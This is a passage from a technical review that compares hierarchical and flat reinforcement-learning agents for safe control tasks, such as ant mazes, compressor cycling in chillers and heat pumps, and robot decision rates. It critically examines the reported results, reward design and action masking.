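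Ascari and colleagues did not compare their agent with a shielded flat agent. On the large map, such an agent might have been safe but still failed, since the unshielded flat agent could not find the goal. The shield made learning safer, but it seems to have been the options that made the task learnable.

### Safe agents that stand still

Flat agents with a safety signal often have the opposite problem, staying safe without doing the task. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* compares a hierarchical method, ITES, with flat methods designed to stay within a cost limit. In two of the tasks, a simulated ant walks through a C-shaped or W-shaped maze, and each step too close to a wall adds 1 to the cost. In the third, a robot arm with seven joints pushes an object to a target, and each step the object spends in a hazardous area adds 1. The results below give the success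 rate, then the average cost per episode.

| Agent | C-maze (limit 25) | W-maze (limit 200) | Pusher (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITES, hierarchical | 88%, 15.2 | 35%, 183 | 42%, 12.8 |
| SafeDreamer | 0%, 13.0 | 0%, 216.3 | 0%, 6.7 |
| CUP | 0%, 6.8 | 0%, 103.5 | 1%, 46.1 |
| FOCOPS | 0%, 19.4 | 0%, 141.0 | 0%, 55.8 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 20%, 41.2 | 0%, 105.0 | 0%, 51.3 |
| TD3, Lagrangian | 13%, 133.5 | 0%, 128.7 | 5%, 54.7 |
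| TD3, Lagrangian and curriculum | 38%, 83.6 | 5%, 154.0 | – |

The flat agents never learned to walk the ant round the obstacle. The researchers blame the reward, which depends on the straight-line distance to the goal. Going round the obstacle lowers the reward for a while before the ant can earn a higher one. CUP had the lowest cost in the C-maze because its ant stayed where it was.

A low cost is weak evidence of safe control unless the agent also completes its task. An agent that fails its task can still have a high cost. SafeDreamer exceeded the cost limit in the W-maze without ever reaching the goal, perhaps because its ant got stuck near a wall.

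Other studies report the same pattern. In Lu and colleagues' maze with hazards, two flat methods with cost limits succeeded in about 0% of runs, while the constrained hierarchy succeeded in nearly all. In a task where the agent had to avoid puddles, Pankayaraj and Varakantham found that one flat method reached the goal at first but violated the limit, then stopped reaching the goal as it learned to stay within the limit. Feng, Parimi and Williams (2025) observe that safe reinforcement learning fails on long tasks, and they place a graph planner above a learned safe policy.

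This is good evidence for the weakest form of the claim, the one about learning, but weaker evidence that the agent has to be hierarchical. Nachum and colleagues had already shown that flat agents can solve some ant tasks if they explore better, and the ITES comparison did not include their methods. The nearest equivalent it included was TD3 with a curriculum, which gives the agent easier intermediate goals after it fails. The curriculum raised success in the C-maze from 13% to 38%, but the agent's safety cost was more than three times the limit.

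The gap is also much smaller on short tasks. Safety Gym, a widely used set of safety benchmarks, includes a task in which a simple robot must reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards. In a version that rewards the robot only when it reaches a goal, ITES scored 8.64 with a cost of 33.5, against a limit of 40. The flat method FOCOPS scored 7.64 with a cost of 22.9, which is 88% of the reward with about two-thirds of the cost.

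Whether ITES counts as safe depends on how generous the cost limits are. In the W-maze, its cost of 183 was within the limit of 200, but it means that the ant spent more than a third of a 500-step episode too close to a wall. That would be unacceptable if each of those steps could damage a real robot.

The cost in the C-maze also varied widely. The researchers report that ITES met the limit consistently across training runs, but they give an average cost of 15.2 with a standard deviation of 17.3. If that standard deviation describes the five runs, at least one run must have exceeded 25, because five costs between 0 and 25 with that average cannot vary so much.

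### Safety at one level or both

ITES builds on HRAC, a hierarchical method that has no safety terms and whose high-level policy sets only nearby subgoals. ITES adds a cost model, which estimates whether a position is safe, and a world model, which predicts what happens after each action. In the mazes, ITES picks a new subgoal every 20 steps.

The high-level policy learns to prefer subgoals that the cost model rates as safe. However, it sometimes picked a safe subgoal that was behind an obstacle and hard for the low-level policy to reach. The researchers therefore added an estimate of the total cost for the rest of the episode, with a Lagrangian penalty when this estimate exceeds the limit.

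A robot heading for a safe subgoal can still move unsafely on the way, for example by cutting a corner or going too fast. During training, the low-level policy therefore runs in the world model for a random number of steps and learns to avoid ending up in positions that the cost model rates as unsafe. Adding up the cost at every imagined step worked worse, partly because errors in the world model accumulate.

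The team removed these safeguards one level at a time in the C-maze. Safety terms at the high level substantially reduced safety violations. Adding them at the low level reduced violations further and made their number less variable, because an agent given only safe subgoals could still act unsafely on the way to them.

A flat version of ITES was less safe than the full method, but it also lacked the full method's estimate of cost for the whole episode. A flat agent can learn such an estimate, as Goodall and Belardinelli's did, so the test does not show that the subgoals made the full method safer.

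HRAC is another hierarchical method without a safety signal. The researchers compared ITES with HRAC and with HRAC-LAG, which adds a Lagrangian penalty to the high-level policy. All three reached the goal in about 90% of tests in the C-maze, so HRAC needed no safety terms to solve the task. ITES reduced the cost by 42%, which the researchers attribute to its world and cost models, whereas HRAC-LAG relies on noisy cost estimates.

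On the pushing task, ITES also improved the success rate by 18% over HRAC. The researchers suggest that the cost gave the agent an extra learning signal that helped it find a good way to push the object. If so, the cost provided some of the guidance that engineers usually expect from reward shaping.

Other methods apply the limit at only one level. *Safe Robot Navigation Using Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced Safe HIRO, which adds a safety layer that modifies the low-level policy. In simulation, Safe HIRO kept more of its performance than a flat agent with constraints. *Safe and Efficient Operation with Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Schmoeller da Roza, Roscher and Günnemann, 2023) also puts the constraint at the low level and reports a similar advantage.

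Safe HIRO's safety layer needs a cost that changes smoothly, for example with the distance to a wall, so it cannot learn from a cost that is 1 in the danger zone and 0 elsewhere. The ITES team gave Safe HIRO a smoother cost when they compared the two methods on a simulated car. Safe HIRO earned a reward of 216 and ITES earned 750. Safe HIRO had the better safety score, but that score depends on speed and distance from the walls, and both methods kept out of the danger zone.

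Dividing one overall safety limit among many low-level subtasks is difficult. Suppose an episode has five subtasks and a limit of 30, and each step into a pit counts as 10 toward it. If the high-level policy gives each subtask an equal budget of 6, the agent can't step into a pit without exceeding a subtask's budget, although the overall limit allows three such steps. If the high-level policy instead chooses the budgets, it has to learn about a very large number of combinations of subgoals and budgets, and the low-level policy has to perform well under all of them.

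Pankayaraj and Varakantham avoid this by enforcing the limit only at the high level, while the low-level policy tries to reach each subgoal at the lowest cost. They also had to change the low-level reward. Hierarchical agents usually earn more as they get closer to a subgoal, but if the subgoal lies beyond a pit, the agent can collect most of that reward by stopping at the edge. The new reward is positive only when the agent reaches the subgoal, and it subtracts a weighted cost.

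Lu and colleagues replaced the learned high-level policy with a search. A low-level agent first learns to travel between nearby points and to estimate the range of costs for each trip. The search then combines these trips into routes, rejecting any trip that would take the route's predicted cost over the limit. The limit can therefore change without retraining. In a maze with fixed costs, 4%, 6% and 6% of runs exceeded limits of 4, 7 and 10, respectively.

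The search can also limit the average cost of the worst runs. In the maze with random costs, the strictest setting capped this average at 10 for the worst 10% of runs, but it reached 12.11. Lu and colleagues prove that, if the estimates of distance and cost are accurate, their search respects the limit and approaches the best route as it samples more points. They attribute the overshoot to approximations in the learned costs.

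### What people still had to supply

Each of these methods needs someone to write a rule, define a cost or choose a measure of risk, because none of them learns what is dangerous from the task reward alone. Most also need other design work.

| Method | Safety signal | Other parts supplied by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ascari and colleagues | Logic rules for unsafe moves | Four driving options; accurate sensors for nearby hazards |
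| ITES | Cost for each unsafe step, with a limit | Mapping from states to goals; time between subgoals; weights for the safety terms |
| Pankayaraj and Varakantham | Cost for each pit or puddle, with a limit | Subgoals marked on the map; weight of the cost at the low level |
| Lu and colleagues | Cost for each step in a hazard, with a limit | Search settings; how cautiously to treat the worst runs |
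| Jain and colleagues | Penalty for unpredictable outcomes | Number of options; weight of the penalty |
| Safe HIRO | Cost that changes smoothly near a hazard | Safety layer for the low-level policy |

Like the compressor's dwell time, some of these safety requirements are easier to specify than a reward penalty. Ascari and colleagues' rules forbid moves into a square that holds a pedestrian or belongs to the military zone. But the researchers assume that the rules are correct and that the sensors make no mistakes. They also provide options that suit the street grid, and leave learning options safely to future work.

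The mapping in ITES defines which parts of the agent's state count as a goal. For the ant, these could be its coordinates but not its joint angles. The researchers had to design the mapping separately for each task, which they name as a limitation, especially for agents that learn from images.

ITES also reintroduces the tuning that hierarchy was supposed to reduce. Its safety terms have one weight for the high-level policy and another for the low-level policy, and the researchers chose both by experiment. For the ant and the robot arm, the weights were 800 and 6. For the simpler robots in Safety Gym, they were 10 and 0.001, which are 80 and 6,000 times smaller.

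## Who writes the rewards inside the hierarchy

ITES needed a safety weight for each level, and most hierarchies also need an intrinsic reward for the low-level policy. If an engineer has to write and tune all of these, hierarchy may only move the design work elsewhere, which would undercut the claim that it saves labour.

### What the low-level policy learns from

The easiest approach is to give the low-level policy only the task reward. Henaff and colleagues tried this, and their hierarchy did no better than flat agents. They also describe a failure that earlier researchers had seen, in which the high-level policy learns to end every option after one step, making the agent effectively flat. And if the task reward favours cycling a compressor, both levels learn from the same flawed reward.

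Rewarding the low-level policy for getting closer to a subgoal removes the need to write a separate formula for each subtask. But someone still has to decide which measurements make up the subgoal, and the policy is rewarded for nothing else. Suppose the subgoal is to keep a cold store at exactly 4 °C, and the policy can switch the compressor on and off. The best way to stay at 4 °C is to run the compressor in short bursts, so the intrinsic reward brings back the original problem.

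The engineer can also write a separate reward for each option. In a small game that Henaff and colleagues designed, the agent faces a horde of zombies too large to fight at once and has to retreat to a temple to heal. Healing fully can take more than 100 steps and earns no points. Their hierarchical agent had one option rewarded for points and another rewarded for health. It kept improving long after the flat agents, including one with both rewards, had stalled at about five kills.

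Each option, however, learns as if it will stay in control until the episode ends. A compressor option rewarded only for saving electricity would turn the compressor off and leave it off. The food would then spoil unless the high-level policy ended that option in time.

### Letting the high-level policy set the weights

Matthews and colleagues extended this system in Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces. Their high-level policy gives every reward a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the next stretch of play, instead of picking one reward. A single low-level policy takes those weights as an input and maximises the weighted sum. Five rewards give 3⁵ = 243 settings to choose from instead of five. They did this to shrink the second term of the regret formula, the loss from behaviour that the options cannot express.

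In NetHack the five rewards were for uncovering the map, going up a dungeon level, improving armour, eating and gaining experience. The first was also the task reward. Although the game is about descending, the agent sometimes needs to go up, because one branch of the dungeon begins at an upward staircase, and an agent that has walked past the entrance to another branch must go back up to find it.

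Matthews and colleagues suggest reading their method as automatic tuning. An engineer who adds four bonuses to a flat agent's reward has to find a weight for each, and three candidate values per bonus make 81 combinations. With five training runs per setting, and runs that tended to need more than 10 billion steps each, a full search would have taken over 4 trillion steps. The team instead tested each bonus alone and all four together. The hierarchy searches for weights as it trains and can also change them during a game, which is impossible with a fixed sum.

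The hierarchy trailed the flat agents for roughly the first 5 billion of 40 billion steps, then overtook them and finished with the highest return. It found the branch with the upward staircase about twice as often as the next best agent. The slow start counts against the usual argument that hierarchies need less experience, and 5 billion steps is far more than any physical plant could supply.

The flat agent in this comparison used PPO, a standard learning algorithm. It could have been given all five rewards, but the version in the main results had only the map reward and the bonus for going up, because that was the best of the settings the team tried. An untried combination may work better. Adding the rewards one at a time gave stronger evidence for automatic tuning. As the set grew from two rewards to five, the new method generally improved, while Henaff and colleagues' method, which has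 to pick one reward at a time, got worse. This suggests that an engineer could add a bonus that might help and let the agent ignore it when it doesn't.

Matthews and colleagues credit exploration because of a test that varied how far ahead each agent looked. The flat agent's return rose with its discount factor up to 0.9995 and then collapsed. Changing the high-level policy's discount factor made little difference, and the hierarchy beat the best flat agent even at a value close to 0.99. At 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.00004 of an immediate one, compared with 0.61 at 0.9995, so the high-level policy is unlikely to have been planning over long stretches.

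This supports exploration as the explanation only by elimination, because Matthews and colleagues did not repeat the test that Nachum and colleagues ran with the ant, in which a flat agent trained on the hierarchy's experience. Some of the foresight may also have come from the low-level policy's discount factor, which stayed at 0.999 throughout and gives a reward 1,000 steps away a weight of 0.37.

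The high-level policy chooses the weights to raise the task reward, which matters for safety. If an engineer adds a penalty for each compressor switch to the set of five but leaves wear out of the task reward, the agent will learn to give that penalty a weight of zero whenever rapid switching earns more. An engineer tuning by hand would notice the compressor cycling and raise the weight. The method can therefore take over the search for bonuses that help learning, but somebody would still have to choose the weights that are part of the task reward itself, such as those the chiller team found by grid search.

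### One reward for choosing and another for doing

Many rules about behaviour concern the order of subtasks or the way an agent carries them out. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) write a separate reward for each level to express such rules. The high-level reward r_H(o⁻, s, o) depends on the previous subtask o⁻, the state s and the new subtask o. The low-level reward r_L(s, o, a) depends on the state, the current subtask and the basic action a. Both are added to existing rewards for the task and for completing each subtask.

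A person describes the rule in English, and the language model GPT-4o writes the rewards as code. The team generated 24 candidates for each test, discarded those that did not run, trained agents on the rest and kept the agents that completed the task. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote flat rewards, which depend only on the state and the basic action. The table gives the share of the remaining agents that followed each rule perfectly.

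| Rule | No reward for the rule | Flat reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World: deliver all of one supply before the other | 20% | 12.5% | 76.9% |
| Rescue World: avoid danger zones while carrying supplies | 0% | 62.5% | 76.9% |
| iTHOR: alternate between apples and eggs | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |
| iTHOR: keep away from a stool when handling eggs | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Kitchen: chop vegetables in a given order | 0% | 10% | 92.9% |

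Rescue World is a grid in which a robot delivers supplies, iTHOR simulates a household, and Kitchen comes from a cooking game. The team also asked 30 people to watch videos of the agents and rate them from 1 to 5. In Kitchen, the agents with separate rewards averaged 4.47 and those with flat rewards 1.70. For the order of deliveries in Rescue World, the averages were 4.76 and 2.42, but the ratings for avoiding danger zones were similar. The state indicates whether an agent is carrying something, so a flat reward can express the rule about danger zones.

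Every agent in the table is hierarchical, including those with flat rewards, so the experiment compares two ways of writing a reward and does not test a flat agent. The first column is also a small test of whether hierarchy alone makes an agent safe. Its five agents were trained without a reward for the rule, and none of them stayed out of the danger zones, although they had the same two levels as the others.

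The Kitchen result is less dramatic than it looks. The percentages correspond to 13 of 14 agents and 1 of 10, because many candidates had already dropped out. Out of all 24 candidates of each kind, separate rewards produced a good agent 54% of the time and flat rewards 4%. When an expert wrote the rewards, agents with either kind followed the chopping rule every time. Flat rewards were harder for the language model to write because they had to identify the vegetable being chopped from coordinates, while separate rewards could refer to a subtask called "chop onion".

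For the two rules about the order of deliveries, even an expert's flat reward never produced a fully compliant agent. Qian and colleagues prove that no flat reward can express some rules. For example, two subtasks may leave the agent in the same state, while a rule requires what it does next to depend on which subtask it just finished. A flat reward can't distinguish these cases because it receives the same state in both. The high-level reward can, because it also receives the previous subtask.

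The proof assumes that the state does not record the previous subtask. If the state holds the previous subtask, the current one and a flag that marks the first step of a subtask, a single formula can contain both rewards:

r = r_L(s, o, a) + r_H(o⁻, s, o) on the first step of a subtask,
r = r_L(s, o, a) on every other step.

This is an ordinary reward over the enlarged state and the action. One policy that maximises the sum may still behave differently from two policies that each maximise their own part. Qian and colleagues enlarge the state in the same way when they define the high-level decision problem, but they do not give their flat rewards the extra information. Their instructions also forbid the code to store anything between steps, so the language model often made up variables for the last item delivered.

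A flat agent, which has no subtasks, needs even less. For the delivery rule, the state could record whether the last item was food or medicine, and the reward could add a bonus for delivering the same kind again. The stool rule is harder because a flat agent has no chosen subtask to show that it is heading for an egg. The state could count the steps spent near the stool since the last delivery, and the reward could penalize them when the agent picks up an egg. That penalty comes late, so the agent would probably take longer to learn from it.

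The proof establishes the value of memory, but a high-level reward's only memory is one previous subtask. It therefore cannot enforce a limit of six compressor switches in 12 hours unless the state includes a counter, and with a counter a flat reward can enforce the limit too. The chiller simulation raised the same issue, since its flat agent seems to have had no clock.

Separate rewards make such rules easier to write, which supports the claim about labour. But people had already supplied the subtasks, the reward for completing each one and a threshold for success. In Kitchen they also supplied ready-made low-level controllers and some demonstrations. Some tuning was still needed in iTHOR, where whether the agent alternated between apples and eggs depended heavily on the scale of the reward, so the researchers told the language model how long each subtask usually lasts.

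### Getting the shaping from a plan

Other researchers use a coarse plan of the task to generate shaping rewards, so hierarchy and reward shaping work together. In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues start with a simplified model, such as a map of rooms and the doors between them. They first solve this model, which is easy, to get a value for every room. When the agent trains in the full environment, the shaping potential of each position is the value of its room. The engineer supplies the simplified model, and the algorithm computes the shaping rewards from it.

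However, training episodes usually end after a fixed time, so the total shaping reward depends on the potential where the agent stops as well as where it starts. Setting the final potential to zero keeps the optimal policy unchanged. But suppose the starting room has a potential of 0.5 and the room next to the goal has 0.9. With a final potential of zero, an agent that almost reaches the goal and one that never leaves the first room both get −0.5 from shaping. If the final potential is kept, the first agent gets about 0.4 and the second gets 0 (ignoring discounting). The agent is then rewarded for getting closer to the goal, but the optimal policy may change.

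Cipollone and colleagues keep the helpful version and train two learners on the same experience. One learns from the shaped reward and chooses the actions, while the other learns from the original reward and provides the final policy. In a map of eight rooms, their agent steadily learned the best route, but an ordinary learner did not in a reasonable time. Adding false passages to the room map slowed learning but did not prevent it.

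The final policy is flat, and the hierarchy exists only in the plan that guided its training. Training converges to the optimal policy for the original reward, so the plan cannot correct errors in that reward.

Jewett and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control*, use an expert's simplified model twice. It supplies the potential, as in the room map, and it also gives the agent its next subgoal. They compared the full method with two partial ones in simulated mazes where the agent earns a point only for completing the task:

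| Method | Fetching a key to open a door | Crossing a room with walls of lava |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping and subgoals | Solved, even on larger maps | Clearly the best |
| Shaping only | Close behind, but worse on larger maps | Struggled when the lava moved |
| Subgoals only | Solved eventually | Failed with a single wall |

Subgoals alone did badly because the agent rarely earned the point, and shaping alone did badly because the lava was in a different place in every episode. The state already contains everything needed to compute the next subgoal, and Jewett and Saisubramanian use this fact to prove that adding subgoals does not change the best attainable policy. In principle, then, the agent with shaping alone could have learned to plan around the lava, but with subgoals the planner did this for it.

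The planner can issue a new subgoal as soon as the agent enters a new part of the map. It never commits the agent to a subgoal for a fixed time, so it would not enforce a minimum dwell time for a compressor. The agent avoids the lava because the expert marked it on the map.

Writing a good map also takes care. The expert's map was useless for the lava task when it described only rooms, because that task takes place in a single room. With the finer grid, a naive version put both sides of a locked door in the same cell, because a door is thinner than a grid cell, and the planner would then send the agent to a place it could not reach. The researchers fixed this by assigning the space on each side of the door to the neighbouring cell.

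### Ranking the requirements

An engineer can also reduce the tuning without dividing control. *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) builds a reward from a ranked list of requirements, with safety first, then the target, then comfort. The method is called hierarchical because of this ranking, and a single flat policy controls the machine.

Each requirement gets a score. A safety requirement scores 1 or 0, and the others score anywhere from 0 to 1. The potential Ψ adds up all the scores after multiplying each one by the scores of every requirement that ranks above it. In their driving example, a car must not hit the walls, should complete a lap and has five comfort requirements, including speed limits and smooth steering. Halfway round the lap, with four comfort requirements fully met and the fifth at zero, the potential is

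1 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 × 4 = 3.5.

If the car touches a wall, its safety score becomes 0 and so does the whole sum. The engineer has to choose thresholds, such as the top speed, but no weights.

*Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) compared an earlier version of the ranked list with rewards written by experts and with weighted sums. On the hardest task, a two-legged robot crossing ground with holes and obstacles, agents trained with the ranked list finished safely in 85% of tests, compared with 29% for those trained with the expert's reward and 3% for those trained with weighted sums. On the driving task, agents trained with each method finished safely in 69% to 75% of tests, so the ranking made little difference there.

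The researchers prove that their shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. This is puzzling because the underlying reward depends only on completing the task, yet the comfort requirements changed how the car drove. With them, the car stayed under the speed limit 99% of the time, compared with 36% without them, and steered smoothly 70% of the time instead of 32%.

The answer may lie in the discount factor. The shaping term in the paper is Ψ(s') − Ψ(s), with no γ, and the proof assumes that there is no discounting. Berducci and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99. If their code follows the printed formula, the intermediate potentials no longer cancel. Over an episode of T steps, the shaping adds up to

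−Ψ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Ψ(s₁) + γΨ(s₂) + … + γᵀ⁻²Ψ(s_T₋₁)] + γᵀ⁻¹Ψ(s_T).

The weights on the potentials after the start sum to 1, so the agent earns the weighted average of those potentials minus the starting potential. In the driving task that average can approach 7, with up to 5 coming from comfort, while completing the lap earns 1. The shaping would then change the objective, which is presumably what the engineer wanted. The method would also be working as ordinary reward engineering, with the ranked list in place of hand-set weights.

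### Counting the design choices

For the zombie game and NetHack, the researchers list the settings of their flat and hierarchical agents, so the settings can be counted directly. The table leaves out settings that both agents share, such as network size, and anything fixed at 1 for both. Only the flat agents have extra rewards.

| Choices to make | Zombies, flat | Zombies, hierarchical | NetHack, flat | NetHack, hierarchical |
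|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Extra rewards | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Scales of the extra rewards | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Settings for the high-level policy | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 3 | 6 | 9 | 16 |

In both games, the high-level policy needs a scale for its reward, a strength for its exploration bonus and a set of permitted durations. In NetHack, it also needs its own discount factor and three decisions about how to represent the weights. Even with automatic tuning, Matthews and colleagues set the four scales by hand at 100, 250, 0.1 and 4, and the high-level policy chooses what fraction of each to apply.

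Some choices are harder than others, which a count does not show. The high-level reward was scaled by 0.001 in both games, so an engineer might be able to reuse that scale in a third, but a scale for health or armour makes sense only in the game it was written for.

The number of values researchers tried gives a better idea of the work. For the zombie game, Henaff and colleagues list five values for the flat agent's health bonus, and values that make 18 combinations for the hierarchical agent. When an algorithm generated the option rewards, nobody had to write a health reward, but the algorithm had its own settings, and the number of combinations rose to 135.

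## Flat agents with a priced or restricted hazard

An engineer can also use a single policy and either penalize the agent for the hazard or forbid it. The chiller team tried penalizing frequent cycling and gave up. Other studies of heat pumps, cooling plants and robots have had more success. A hierarchy has to outperform these simpler methods to justify its added complexity.

### A price for each start

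In *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, Faizan Ahmed, Aniket Dixit and James Brusey trained flat agents to heat a simulated house. Every 15 minutes, the agent sets the heat pump's compressor anywhere between off and full capacity. The reward subtracts 1 point for each degree-hour outside the comfort band, 1 for each euro of electricity and 0.0133 for each compressor start. The last figure is the cost of a new compressor, about €2,000, divided by its 150,000 rated starts. The reward subtracts more for starts less than an hour apart. The agent also observes whether the compressor was on and for how long, information the flat chiller agents probably lacked.

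The team trained two standard algorithms, SAC and PPO, on this same reward and tested both on a cold fortnight and a typical one.

| Fortnight and controller | Starts per day | Discomfort (degree-hours) | Electricity cost, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, built-in controller | 1.07 | 8.4 | €0.91 |
| Cold, SAC | 0 | 0.8 | €1.01 |
| Cold, PPO | 4.29 | 6.9 | €0.63 |
| Typical, built-in controller | 1.50 | 9.4 | €0.41 |
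| Typical, SAC | 0 | 6.3 | €0.63 |
| Typical, PPO | 2.64 | 9.1 | €0.26 |

SAC kept the compressor on throughout and varied its capacity. PPO left it off for 61% of the cold fortnight and 82% of the typical one, and ran it at full capacity the rest of the time.

The printed electricity costs only make sense per square metre. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, used the same simulated house, which has 192 square metres of floor and a heat pump whose fan and water pump draw about 531 watts. The 3.5 kilowatt-hours that Ahmed and colleagues print for the built-in controller in the cold fortnight would run that fan and pump for less than seven hours. For the whole house, SAC's extra electricity in the cold fortnight costs about €20, while the 15 starts it avoided are worth €0.20. Ahmed and colleagues compare that €0.20 with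 an electricity premium of €0.10, which appears to be per square metre, and so conclude that the reduced wear pays for the extra electricity twice over. In the typical fortnight, the electricity cost rose by 53%, or about €42 for the whole house.

The unit also affects which agent did better on its own reward. The printed formula penalises the whole heat pump's electricity use. Under that formula, and excluding the surcharge, whose size the researchers do not give, PPO would have lost about 129 points over the cold fortnight and SAC about 195. SAC would then have been gentle because it fell short of the optimum, as the chiller hierarchy did. If the training code instead applied the penalty per square metre, the totals would be 8.3 for PPO and 1.8 for SAC, and PPO would have learned badly.

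SAC's zero also depends on counting any command above 0.1% of capacity as "on". A real variable-speed compressor needs at least 10% to 20% to run. SAC averaged 9.8% in the typical fortnight, so it must have spent much of that time at levels a real machine could not hold. Both agents trained on a fast, uncalibrated approximation of the house but were tested in the detailed simulator.

The result still shows that a flat agent can learn to avoid restarts under a reward with one switching term, sized from a price and a data sheet instead of by a search. It is unclear how much that term contributed, because the team trained no agent without it. They attribute the result partly to SAC's bonus for varied actions, which draws the agent away from the extremes of off and full power.

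The opposite results for SAC and PPO show that a sensible reward does not determine the behaviour, but the difference may not hold for the two algorithms in general. The team used the same learning rate for both and did not report how many times it trained each. Liebeskind and colleagues tuned SAC and another algorithm, DDPG, separately on the same house and found that both could reach nearly the same combinations of comfort and energy use. They did not test PPO or count starts.

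A correct price can also be too small to stop an agent from switching the compressor on and off. At 4.29 starts a day, PPO would take 96 years to use up the compressor's 150,000 starts, so its cycling hardly matters by the study's figures. A compressor that started every ten minutes would use them up in under three years.

### Cooling plants that count their switches

*Optimal Control of District Cooling Energy Plant with Reinforcement Learning and MPC* (Guo, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2023) reports switch counts. The simulated plant has up to seven chillers and a tank that stores cold water for use when electricity is expensive. Every ten minutes, a flat agent chose the number of running chillers and four flow rates. Its objective covered the electricity bill and the cooling load, but not switching. The team compared the agent with a hand-written rule and with model predictive control, which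 uses a model of the plant to plan the next 24 hours, carries out the first step and then plans again.

| Controller | Electricity cost for one week | Chiller switches |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | $3,308 | 45 |
| Flat agent | $2,752 | 114 |
| Model predictive control | $2,709 | 65 |

An early version of the predictive controller also switched extremely often. The team fixed this with a filter rather than a switching cost. The controller first plans with fractional numbers of chillers, such as 2.4. The filter averages this plan over two hours, rounds it up and evens out any stretch where the number still keeps changing. The controller then recalculates the flow rates to match. With the filter, the controller made 43% fewer switches than the flat agent and had a slightly lower bill, although perfect forecasts helped reduce the bill. The team did not try a filter or a switching cost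 on the flat agent.

One sentence in the paper says that the flat agent cycles less than the rule, which contradicts the counts. The sentence is probably left over from an earlier version, *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of a District Cooling Energy Plant* (2022), in which the agent did cycle less than a cruder rule. Whether an agent seems to cycle little therefore depends partly on the baseline, which is another reason to report the number of switches.

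A reward term discourages violations but does not rule them out. Musgrave and colleagues used a reward that discouraged switching in campus chillers. They found that their agent ran chillers below the permitted minimum load more often than the old rule did, though only briefly and when demand was very low.

An optimiser with a switching term also needs tuning. In *Data Center Chiller Plant Optimization via Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026), one weight discourages switching, another penalises missing the cooling load, and the engineer has to balance them. Switching costs may also be difficult to quantify, even for an experienced operator, according to *Management strategies for run-of-river hydropower plants* (2020).

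A flat agent can also switch less by deciding less often. In *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, an agent that decided only once an hour came close to the best result of an exhaustive search. This suggests that the interval was not what made the hourly controller in the chiller study fail so badly. The successful agent did need an adjusted reward, from which the researchers subtracted the cost that a reference controller would have incurred in the same hour. This removed variation caused by weather and demand without changing the optimal policy, because the agent's choices don't affect the reference cost.

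### Forbidding the switch

A mask removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. A mask that enforces a minimum dwell time needs only a clock. *Holding the Cold* (2026) describes such a rule for industrial refrigeration, in which a compressor must stay on for a set number of minutes once it starts. It may then remove more heat than the rooms require, but the rooms store the extra cold, so the compressor can stay off for a while afterwards.

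Physics can sometimes supply the minimum time. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) considers a system that switches between controllers. After a switch, an error can grow by a factor of up to κ, and it then shrinks by a factor of ρ at each step. The state stays bounded if every controller remains in charge for more than

log κ / log(1/ρ)

steps. With κ = 4 and ρ = 0.9, the minimum is 14 steps. The algorithm already makes switches rare by choosing controllers in a way that favours keeping the current one. But two rare switches can still occur close together, so it adds a filter that enforces the minimum.

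Masks can also make learning easier. In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025), an agent manages electricity consumption and may choose "off" only a limited number of times. Without a mask, it never learned an effective policy. The mask allows "off" only when forecast consumption exceeds a threshold, which the engineer has to choose. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) argues that penalizing a forbidden action is a poor substitute for masking it, because the agent has to work out from a noisy reward a fixed rule that the engineer could have given it directly.

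If several rules together forbid every action, the controller needs a fallback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that in the live chiller trials, the agent handed control back to the plant's existing rules when it had no safe action.

### Choosing how long to hold an action

An agent can choose how long to hold each action without a second policy. In *TARC*, Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy to pick both the action and its duration in steps. Each decision incurs a fixed penalty.

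On a real four-legged robot, the agent made 365 decisions per 1,000 steps and earned more task reward than one that decided at every step. On a radio-controlled car, it earned about the same reward as the every-step agent, while total throttle movement, which the researchers treat as a measure of wear, fell by 21%.

They also trained an agent for the four-legged robot with a fixed rate of 20 decisions a second, close to the adaptive agent's average. In simulation, the two earned similar average rewards, but the fixed-rate agent's reward ranged from 21.5 to 31.7 across five training runs, compared with 29.7 to 30.6 for the adaptive agent. Choosing the duration made training more reliable, though a fixed interval could work just as well in a good run.

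The penalty per decision needed tuning. For the four-legged robot, a penalty of 0.001 had no effect, 0.005 cut the decision rate by more than half, and 0.05 ruined the task reward. For the car, the penalty hardly mattered. The designers largely set the decision rate through their choice of the longest permitted hold, with the agent making about 10 decisions a second when the limit was 4 steps, 7.5 when it was 5, and 4 when it was 10.

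The engineer can instead set a budget for the number of decisions and let the algorithm adjust the penalty. For four budgets on the simulated robot, the actual decision rate came within 5% of the target on average. The budget still limits only the average rate, and the agent can choose a one-step hold at any time, so this method does not enforce a minimum dwell time.

When somebody pushed the robot as it stood still, the agent went from making 16.7 decisions a second to 50. The agent cannot react while it holds an action, but a hold lasts at most ten steps, which limits the delay to 0.2 seconds. *Select before Act* (2025) describes methods that avoid this delay by deciding at every step whether to repeat the last action. Its own method decides this separately for each motor. These methods handle emergencies better, but they also let the agent end a hold whenever doing so earns more reward.

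### Penalties for jerky control

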